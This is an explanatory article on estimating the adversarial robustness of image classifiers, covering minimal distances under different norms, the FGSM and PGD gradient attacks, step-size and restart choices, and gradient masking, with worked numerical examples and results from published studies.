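# Estimating adversarial robustness as a minimum over several attacks, and why the training attack should not be the test

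## What robustness measures and why attacks can only bound it from above

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier takes pixel brightness values and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions whose weights come from training on labelled examples. In 2013 two groups of researchers, one around Christian Szegedy and one around Battista Biggio, described how carefully chosen changes to an image, so slight that a person would hardly notice them, can make a classifier return a wrong label. An input changed on purpose in this way is an adversarial example.

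Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier withstands such changes. In *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from corruption robustness, which concerns accidental damage such as blur, snow or a shift in brightness. Random sampling works well enough for measuring average behaviour under accidental damage, but it is poor at finding rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. An adversary searches for the fault directly, so adversarial robustness concerns the worst case.

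### Measuring a change to an input

To a classifier, an input is a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per number. The small colour images of CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, have 3,072 numbers each. A perturbation is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first. Its size depends on the norm, the rule for measuring length:

- L0 counts the numbers that change at all (strictly speaking it is not a norm, but the literature treats it as one).
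- L1 adds up the absolute changes.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line length.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single number.

The perturbation (0.3, −0.4) therefore has size 2 in L0, 0.7 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 0.4 in L-infinity. Sizes in different norms are not interchangeable, and the gap between them widens with the number of dimensions. A common L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 size of about 1.74, roughly 55 times its L-infinity size.

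A neural network classifier computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. This divides the input space into regions, one or more for each class. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines the decision boundary between these regions as the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score.

### Minimal distance

The minimal distance of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision on it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use this quantity as their definition of robustness at a point. In symbols, for an input x and a perturbation δ:

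d(x) = min ‖δ‖, over all δ such that label(x + δ) ≠ label(x)

Many later works add the condition that x + δ must be a valid input, for example an image with no pixel darker than black. They also often require a wrong label rather than just a different one. The two label requirements are equivalent when the model classifies x correctly. When it misclassifies x, the usual convention sets the distance to zero, since no perturbation is needed.

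For a linear classifier the minimal distance has an exact formula. Take two classes, and let the label depend on the sign of

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂

At the point x = (1, 0.5), the score is f = 3 + 2 = 5, so the label is "positive". The decision boundary is the line where f = 0. To reach it, a perturbation has to lower the score by 5, which means 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ = −5.

Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, limits how much a perturbation of a given size can achieve. The change in score is at most the Lp size of the perturbation times the Lq size of the weight vector w = (3, 4), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. No perturbation smaller than the following can therefore reach the boundary, and one of exactly this size always does:

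Lp distance = |f(x)| / (Lq norm of w), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

Lq is called the dual norm of Lp. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves the formula for every p from 1 to infinity. In the example it gives:

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w = (3, 4) | Minimal distance | A perturbation that reaches the boundary |
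|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L-infinity: 4 | 5/4 = 1.25 | (0, −1.25) |
| L2 | L2: 5 | 5/5 = 1 | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| L-infinity | L1: 7 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | (−0.71, −0.71) |

The best direction depends on the norm. Under L1, the attacker puts the whole perturbation on the coordinate with the larger weight. Under L-infinity, changing one coordinate doesn't limit how far the other can move, so the attacker changes both by the full amount.

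Two details of the example carry over to real models. The score is zero on the boundary, which is a tie, so the attacker must move slightly past it to change the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do this by enlarging their final perturbation by 2%. The condition on valid inputs also matters. If x₁ and x₂ were pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, the score could never fall below zero, and this classifier would have no adversarial examples.

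### From one input to a whole model

Evaluators usually summarise the minimal distances of a test set in one of two ways. The first is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε (epsilon), the attacker's budget. These are the inputs whose minimal distance is greater than ε. The second is the mean or median of the minimal distances, which doesn't require a budget.

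Suppose that a test set has five inputs, with minimal distances 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4. The model gets the first input wrong even without a perturbation. At a budget of 0.5, the model stays correct on only the last two inputs, so robust accuracy is 40%. The mean distance is 0.6 and the median is 0.5.

Both summaries come from the robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the budget. In the example, the curve starts at 80%, the accuracy on unchanged inputs, and drops by 20 points at each of the distances 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, reaching zero at the last. Robust accuracy at any budget is the height of the curve there. The median is the budget at which the curve falls through 50%. The mean is the area under the curve: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) plots the share of errors instead, which is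 the same curve upside down.

A single number from the curve can mislead. A model with half its inputs at distance 0 and half at distance 2 has the same mean distance as a model with every input at distance 1, yet at a budget of 0.5 their robust accuracies are 50% and 100%. Robust accuracy at a single budget can also mislead, because the curves of two models can cross, which reverses their ranking. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested how much published rankings change with the budget, using models from RobustBench, a public ranking that scores each model at one fixed budget. Under L2, 17 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under L-infinity, all ten models for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, moved by at least two.

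The choice of norm can also change the shape of the curve. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or squeezes the curve, because the distances in the table above keep the same ratios at every input. Göpfert and colleagues show that this is no longer true when the boundary is curved. They placed points at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabolic boundary. The L2 curve jumps at a single budget, while the L1 and L-infinity curves change in several steps because the points lie at various distances in those norms.

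### What a successful attack proves

An attack is a procedure that searches for an adversarial example. If an attack succeeds on some input with a perturbation of size 0.8, the minimal distance for that input is at most 0.8, because the minimal distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that succeeds. This holds even if the attack is crude, and anyone can confirm that the perturbation succeeds by running the model once on the changed input. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) uses this bound to estimate distances for deep networks, where computing them directly is not feasible.

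A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget, because the attack may have missed one. Measured distances are therefore either exact or too large, and the robust accuracy computed from them is either exact or too high. A weak attack can make a model appear more robust than it is.

The error can be large. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the same networks with several attacks, expressing each perturbation's L2 length as a fraction of the image's length. For LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, their own method gave an average of 0.2 and the one-step fast gradient sign method gave 1.0. For GoogLeNet, a much larger photograph classifier, the figures were 0.0019 and 0.047. Part of this gap arose because the fast gradient attack used one step size for the whole test set, large enough to fool the network on 90% of it. An evaluator with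 only the fast gradient figures would still have estimated LeNet's robustness at five times the value given by the better attack.

Comparing two attacks cannot show how far the better one's estimate is from the true robust accuracy. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) could compute the true value in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* because their networks were small enough for an exact solver. They tested one digit classifier, which had been trained to be robust, at an L-infinity budget of 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Under projected gradient descent, a strong attack that takes many small steps, the classifier got 39.22% of the test images wrong, including those it misread without any perturbation. The exact figure was 48.98%. Robust accuracy was thus 51%, but the attack alone would have put it at 61%. The attack missed an adversarial example within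 the budget for nearly one image in ten.

The gap was only 0.27 percentage points on a network of the same design at a budget of 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues found that the attack was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the input's minimal distance was close to the budget. So a failed attack is the weakest evidence of robustness for inputs whose minimal distance is just under the budget.

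### Why exact computation does not scale

The linear formula is exact because Hölder's inequality rules out every smaller perturbation. Neural networks have no comparable shortcut. A ReLU unit, a common building block, returns positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Once we fix which units return zero, the whole network is linear. But if k units could each be in either state, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units. Exact solvers can discard many combinations early, though not reliably enough to avoid this exponential growth.

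There is a theoretical reason to expect this difficulty. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given budget is NP-complete. A proposed example is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case where one exists. The proof builds a network that computes a logical formula, so that finding an adversarial example amounts to finding values that make the formula true. Deciding that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete, and nobody knows a general way to prove it that is always short. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that closely related questions are just as hard even for ReLU networks that are only four units wide and take a single number as input.

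These are worst-case results about specially constructed networks, and trained networks might be easier. In practice, finding exact distances for trained networks still takes a lot of computation. Marro and Lombardi computed exact distances for about 4,500 images, using networks of roughly 2,000 to 80,000 weights. The study took about 45,000 core-hours, and the solver still failed to determine the exact distance for an average of 12% of the digit images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images.

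Verification tools have improved since, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the problem remains open. The vision transformers in that competition, small versions of a widely used type of image network, have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights because the organisers of that test had to cut down the design to make it tractable. Their accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images is about 60%, and the perturbation budget is 1/255, a single brightness step. The competition also includes a network with 138 million weights, but only 18 questions about it, with an average time limit of twenty minutes each. Each is a yes-or-no question about one property, so the answer gives less information than a minimal distance would. For most networks in use, then, evaluators have upper bounds from attacks and sometimes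 certified lower bounds, with the true value between them.

### Threat models, adversarial training and gradient masking

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack), and the minimum distance for a targeted attack is never smaller than for an untargeted one. A norm and a budget usually limit what the attacker may do. If a developer claims robustness to L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a larger L2 perturbation does not refute the claim, even if the perturbation's L-infinity norm is tiny. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly. A malware author, for example, needs only to keep the program working and has no reason to keep the change small. They defend the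 limits as precise enough to test, and think that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

As for knowledge, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish four levels:

- White-box attackers have the whole model, including its weights and any defence.
- Transfer-based attackers have the training data and build a substitute model to attack.
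- Score-based attackers can submit inputs and read the model's output probabilities.
- Decision-based attackers can submit inputs but receive only the final label.

The minimal distance is defined without reference to what the attacker knows, so it is the same for all attackers. An attacker's knowledge does affect how close a search is likely to come to that distance. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend assuming an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works.

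The most common defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples generated while it learns. Formally it is a min-max problem. With θ for the weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y, the aim is to find

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is as hard to compute as the minimal distance, so developers let an attack, the training adversary, approximate it from below.

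Many attacks, including the usual training adversaries, follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. Under gradient masking, as *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it, this direction no longer points usefully towards the nearest adversarial examples, although those examples still exist. Some defences mask gradients by design, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and training can also mask them unintentionally.

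## Gradient attacks with one step (FGSM) and with many (PGD)

Gradient attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the whole gradient at once by backpropagation, the same backward pass used in training. Each gradient therefore requires two queries, one forward and one backward. The simplest gradient attack takes one step from the original input, and the most widely used one takes many smaller steps.

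### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It replaces the loss with its first-order approximation. With g for the gradient of the loss at the original input x, a small perturbation δ changes the loss to

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker cannot change L(x), so the aim is to make the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ as large as possible. An L-infinity budget of ε lets every δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the other coordinates do. Each product is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The best perturbation is therefore

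δ = ε · sign(g)

where sign turns positive numbers into 1 and negative numbers into −1, and leaves zero as it is. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the L1 norm of g.

Under an L2 budget the coordinates share one total length, and the sum is largest when δ points straight along the gradient:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The predicted rise is then ε times the L2 norm of g. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this version as the "Fast Gradient L2" method. Under either budget, the predicted rise is ε times the dual norm of g. The exact distance formula for linear classifiers uses the same dual norm.

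Goodfellow and colleagues used this sum to explain why such small changes work. If the gradient's entries have average magnitude m, the sign step raises the loss by about ε × m × n, where n is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The effects of random changes of +ε or −ε mostly cancel out. If the gradient's entries are similar in size, the random total is typically around √n × ε × m, which is about 55 times smaller for a CIFAR-10 image.

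### FGSM on a linear classifier

Take again the classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ at the point (1, 0.5), where the score is 5 and the correct label is "positive". The usual loss for two classes is log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), and its gradient at this point is about (−0.020, −0.027). Both entries are negative, so FGSM lowers both coordinates by ε:

f(1 − ε, 0.5 − ε) = 5 − 7ε

The score reaches zero at ε = 5/7 ≈ 0.71, the exact L-infinity distance to the decision boundary. The L2 version moves in the direction (−0.6, −0.8), so the score is 5 − 5ε and reaches zero at ε = 1, the exact L2 distance.

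In this example, the sign step reaches the boundary at an L2 distance of 0.71 × √2 ≈ 1.01, while the shortest distance is 1. The gap is small because the two weights are nearly equal. For a linear classifier with n weights w, the sign step overstates the L2 distance by a factor of √n × ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁. This factor is about 1.25 when there are many weights and they follow a bell curve around zero, and it approaches √n when one weight is much larger than the rest. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 distance measured with sign steps could be up to 55 times too large, even though the model is linear and the gradient is correct. Evaluators who want L2 distances should use the L2 step.

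### What the first experiments found

Goodfellow and colleagues first tried FGSM where it is exact, on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They went on to models with more classes:

| Model | Data and budget | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong label |
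|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (linear) | MNIST digits, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST digits, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The CIFAR-10 budget applies to images rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5. Budgets of this size are large by later standards, but in 2014 it was news that one quickly computed step could cause so many errors. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

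Later measurements count against that explanation. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of the input space, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the regions on the line from an image to its FGSM example. The line crossed many regions, and tended to cross more than lines in random directions. FGSM can succeed even when the linear approximation is poor, because the attack only has to change the label, not predict the loss accurately.

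If FGSM fails to fool a model, that is only weak evidence that the model is robust. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, write that FGSM was a demonstration of linearity and never a strong test, and that no evaluation should rely on it alone.

### How one step fails on a curved boundary

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that a classifier reads two brightness values between 0 and 1, and returns the correct label as long as this score is positive:

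f(x) = x₂ + 10(x₁ − 0.5)² − 0.15

The decision boundary is a parabola. The input (0.6, 0.3) has a score of 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.25. The gradient of the score is (20(x₁ − 0.5), 1), which is (2, 1) at this input, so FGSM lowers both coordinates.

With a budget of 0.2, the linear approximation predicts that the score will drop by 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6, far more than the attacker needs. But the score at the new point, (0.4, 0.1), is 0.05, so the label is still correct. The step moved x₁ past 0.5, and below that value lowering x₁ raises the score. The point (0.5, 0.1) is also within the budget and has a score of −0.05, so it is an adversarial example. The true L-infinity distance to the boundary is 0.15, reached at (0.5, 0.15).

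A shorter step in the same direction would not help. Lowering both values by s gives a score of 0.25 − 3s + 10s². Its lowest value is 0.025, at s = 0.15, so no step in this direction reaches the boundary.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure this error on real models in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. They use the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. In the example, the margin is f itself. Their "one-step shortfall" is the predicted drop in the margin minus the actual drop, divided by the predicted drop. In the example, it is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6, or two thirds.

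### Getting a distance from one step

FGSM as defined above tests whether the label changes at one budget ε. To get a distance, the evaluator computes the gradient once, keeps the direction fixed, and looks for the smallest ε at which the label changes. If the line in that direction meets the decision boundary, this ε is an upper bound on the minimal distance.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, used FGSM in this way as a baseline. For each image they took the squared L2 length of the smallest successful perturbation, divided it by the number of input values, and then reported the median over images. They compared FGSM with two iterative gradient attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack:

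| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, VGG-19 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.042 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| DeepFool | 0.0043 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0022 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |

The table gives squared lengths, so the ratio between two distances is the square root of the ratio in the table. FGSM's median perturbation was 4.4 times as long as the better iterative attack's on MNIST, 2.1 times as long on CIFAR-10, and between 2.3 and 4.3 times as long on the three ImageNet models.

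Brendel and colleagues, unlike Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, searched for the best step size on each image, but FGSM still overstated the distance by a factor of two to four. Most of this error must therefore come from the direction of the step.

### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio did this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). Their basic iterative method starts from the original image and repeatedly takes a small step along the sign of the gradient. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the update rule, which clips every pixel after each step to keep it within the budget and the valid range. The survey also notes one advantage of the single step, which is that FGSM's adversarial images still worked after being photographed, while the iterative method's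 did not.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the iterative method as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard technique for optimisation under constraints, and started it from a random point. According to Carlini and colleagues, the random start is nearly the only difference between the two methods. For an input x with correct label y and a budget ε, PGD works as follows:

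1. Choose a random point within the budget around x, and clip it to the valid pixel range.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point.
3. Move by a step of size α. Under L-infinity, add α · sign(g). Under L2, add α · g / ‖g‖₂.
4. Project the result back into the budget. Under L-infinity, clip each coordinate to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. Under L2, if the total perturbation is longer than ε, shrink it to length ε.
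5. Clip each coordinate to the valid pixel range.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.
7. Restart from a new random point as often as the computation allows. The attack succeeds on x if any of the runs changes the label.

In one line, with Π for the projection and clipping, an L-infinity step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Clipping to the pixel range cannot move the point back outside the budget, because x is a valid image and clipping never moves a coordinate farther from it. K steps with R restarts take about 2KR queries, so 20 steps with 10 restarts take about 400 queries per image. FGSM takes two, plus one to check the label.

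Two steps on the parabola example illustrate the procedure. The input is again (0.6, 0.3) and the budget is 0.2, so x₁ can range from 0.4 to 0.8 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.5. The step size is 0.1.

- **Random start.** Suppose the random offset is (0.04, −0.06). The attack begins at (0.64, 0.24).
- **First step.** The gradient of the score is (2.8, 1), so the attack lowers both values by 0.1 and reaches (0.54, 0.14). Both values are within their ranges. The score is 0.14 + 0.016 − 0.15 = 0.006, so the label is still just correct.
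- **Second step.** The gradient is now (0.8, 1), and the step leads to (0.44, 0.04). The second value is below its minimum, so the projection raises it to 0.1. At (0.44, 0.1) the score is 0.1 + 0.036 − 0.15 = −0.014, and the label changes.

The valid pixel range made no difference here. If the original x₂ had been 0.15, the range would have raised its lowest permitted value from −0.05 to 0.

The adversarial example has an L-infinity size of 0.2, although the true distance is 0.15. PGD raises the loss as far as it can within the budget and does not favour smaller perturbations. To estimate the distance with PGD, evaluators have to run it at several budgets.

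### Step size

The result depends heavily on α. Here are four attacks on the same input with the same budget, none of them with a random start:

| Attack | Where it ends | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.05 |
| PGD, steps of 0.2 | Alternates between (0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1) | 0.05 |
| PGD, ten steps of 0.01 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.05 |
| PGD, two steps of 0.1 | (0.5, 0.1) | −0.05 |

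With steps of 0.2, PGD would keep jumping back and forth across the low point of the score, however many steps it took. With ten steps of 0.01, it moves in the right direction but can change each coordinate by only 0.1, half the budget.

Steps that are too short have distorted published measurements. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a small neural network that flags phishing links and found PGD weaker than FGSM. Average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30 was 0.725 under PGD and 0.610 under FGSM. Their PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could use at most a third of the largest budget, while FGSM always used all of it. They varied the step size and confirmed that it caused the anomaly. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking whether an iterative attack does worse than a single-step one, because this usually means the iterative attack is faulty.

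Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with momentum, which blends each step with the previous one, for 1,000 steps at step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss usually stopped rising after a few steps. It rose for longer only with extremely small steps, and those runs did not end with better results. Running an attack for 1,000 steps is therefore weak evidence that it is strong. Among the three step sizes they compared across many defended models, ε/4 most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. On some models with masked gradients, the best choice was 2ε, a step long enough to cross the entire budget. Their variant, Auto-PGD, halves the step size when progress stalls, which avoids the need to choose a fixed size.

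### Number of steps

If each run keeps the best point it has found, more steps never weaken the attack, but how much they strengthen it varies widely from model to model. Huang and colleagues tested 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, with a linear classifier on top of each. They used an L2 budget of 0.25, five restarts and two step sizes, and counted only images that the model had classified correctly before the attack. ViT-B/16 still classified 60.1% of these images correctly after 10 steps, but only 8.4% after 200. With the same increase in steps, DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2 percentage points, and 17 of the 42 encoders lost at least 20.

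The survival rate after 10 steps did not predict which models would collapse; its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006. A measure that Huang and colleagues call drift was a better predictor. Drift is the extra drop in the margin that PGD achieves beyond FGSM, divided by the drop that the linear approximation predicts. In the two-step example, PGD lowered the score by 0.264, FGSM lowered it by 0.2, and the linear approximation predicted a drop of 0.6, so the drift is 0.064 / 0.6 ≈ 0.11. The median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later collapse. It makes sense that if ten steps gain a lot over one step against a model, two hundred steps would gain even more.

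Even 200 steps were not always enough to find a successful attack. On five of the encoders, Huang and colleagues ran 500 steps on images that had survived 200. Among images with both a high shortfall and a high drift, 27.9% now failed, compared with at most 9.9% in each of the other groups.

These results seem to conflict with reports that PGD converges quickly. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of a 20-step L-infinity attack on three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. At an attack budget of 0.1, the average loss on all three rose and then levelled off before the twentieth step. The findings probably differ because convergence depends on the model, and because a flat average can hide images that are still moving towards the boundary. Durgule's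 networks were far smaller than the encoders, and two had adversarial training, which often makes the loss smoother.

Durgule also warns against reading robustness from the loss curve. The two adversarially trained networks ended with average losses only 0.05 apart, yet their robust accuracies were 8% and 68%. This contrast is weakened by a difference in attack budget, which was 0.1 for the losses and 0.2 for the accuracies. At 0.1, the robust accuracies were 73% and 75%, about as close as the losses. The experiment does show that the loss curve at one budget is a poor guide to robustness at a larger one.

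The angle between successive gradients is a more useful diagnostic. *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training, compares the first two gradients of a PGD run. If they point almost the same way, a single step would have ended up in nearly the same place. If they diverge, the loss surface is too distorted for one step to be a good substitute. Durgule's measurements confirm that gradient alignment and robustness are different properties. The cosine similarity between early gradients (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged 0.76 on the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 on the more robust network trained at 0.2.

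Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of one brightness level each, though they cite a case that needed a million. The doubling test is worth the extra compute to avoid being wrong about a model like ViT-B/16, but running many more steps can take far longer. Going from 10 to 200 steps raised the attack time for Huang and colleagues' 42 encoders from about 2 to 41 GPU-hours.

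### Random starts and restarts

PGD increases the loss step by step from its starting point, so it can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss although higher values exist elsewhere. Restarting from different random points gives it more chances to find a higher value. Some models also have misleading gradients at the original input, and a random start avoids computing the first gradient there.

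Mądry and colleagues examined how much the starting point matters. They attacked individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from 20 random starts each, and used 100,000 starts for five images from each dataset. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to one another. But the final loss values were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

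From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is close to the best that any attack can do with gradients alone, and called it a "universal" first-order adversary. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses could still exist, and Tjeng and colleagues, using an exact solver, found adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

Similar losses also don't guarantee the same label. Mądry and colleagues' own results for two adversarially trained networks show this. The budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

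| Attack | Steps | Restarts | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD | 7 | 1 | – | 50.0% |
| PGD | 20 | 1 | – | 45.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% | – |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% | – |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% | – |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% | – |

On MNIST, going from 1 to 20 PGD runs of 40 steps lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. For an image close to the decision boundary, a slightly higher loss is enough to change the predicted label, and 20 runs are more likely to reach that loss than one. On CIFAR-10, FGSM alone would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 10 points. Both networks were trained on PGD examples, which tends to raise measured accuracy when the test also uses PGD, so even the lowest figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

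Restarts may matter less for comparing models' robustness than for measuring how robust a single model is. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared vision transformers that use two kinds of attention, which is how these networks combine information from different parts of an image. Using three random starts per image consistently raised the attack's success rate but didn't change which kind was more vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least 10 starts when measuring absolute robustness.

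### The loss function and vanishing gradients

PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use in training. If the model gives the correct class a probability of p_y, the cross-entropy is −log p_y. The probabilities come from the class scores, or logits, z₁ to z_K, through the softmax function, which makes pᵢ proportional to the exponential of zᵢ. Croce and Hein write the gradient with respect to the input as

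∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, with the sum over all wrong classes i

When the model is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so every term in the loss gradient is close to 0. With two classes, the loss gradient is −1/(1 + eᶠ) times the gradient of the margin f. In the linear example, f is 5, so this factor is about −0.0067.

A small gradient does not by itself stop these attacks, because a sign step ignores the gradient's length, as *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) points out, and the L2 step divides by it. The attacks fail when the gradient is too small for the computer to store. Multiplying the score in the linear example by 30 makes the margin 150 and the factor about 10⁻⁶⁵. The 32-bit number format common in neural network software rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. FGSM then returns the original input, and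 PGD never leaves its random starting point. But the multiplication changes no labels, so every minimal distance stays the same.

This effect occurs in defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, the temperature, and removes the division at test time. Removing it multiplies the softmax inputs by the temperature, so the probabilities saturate at 0 and 1. Brendel and colleagues recount that the success rate of gradient attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%, then returned to almost 100% once attackers took gradients of the logits instead. In their own tests, FGSM failed on both distilled networks.

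The same thing can happen without the developers intending it. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on a published CIFAR-10 defence and found that almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss was enough to give a lower and much more accurate estimate of robustness. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) also found that accuracy under PGD changed markedly when the logits were multiplied by factors ranging from 0.001 to 1,000.

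One remedy is to replace cross-entropy with the margin loss from the Carlini–Wagner attack:

CW = −z_y + (largest zᵢ among the wrong classes)

The margin loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong, and its gradient does not shrink as confidence grows. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* shows that this loss is a limiting case of cross-entropy. As the logits grow, the runner-up class outweighs all the other wrong classes, and the cross-entropy gradient approaches the direction of the margin loss's gradient. On a very confident model, cross-entropy would therefore give the right direction if the computer could represent such a small gradient.

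The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could defeat it too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 6 and 2, the DLR loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes the margin loss from −4 to −400 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.5.

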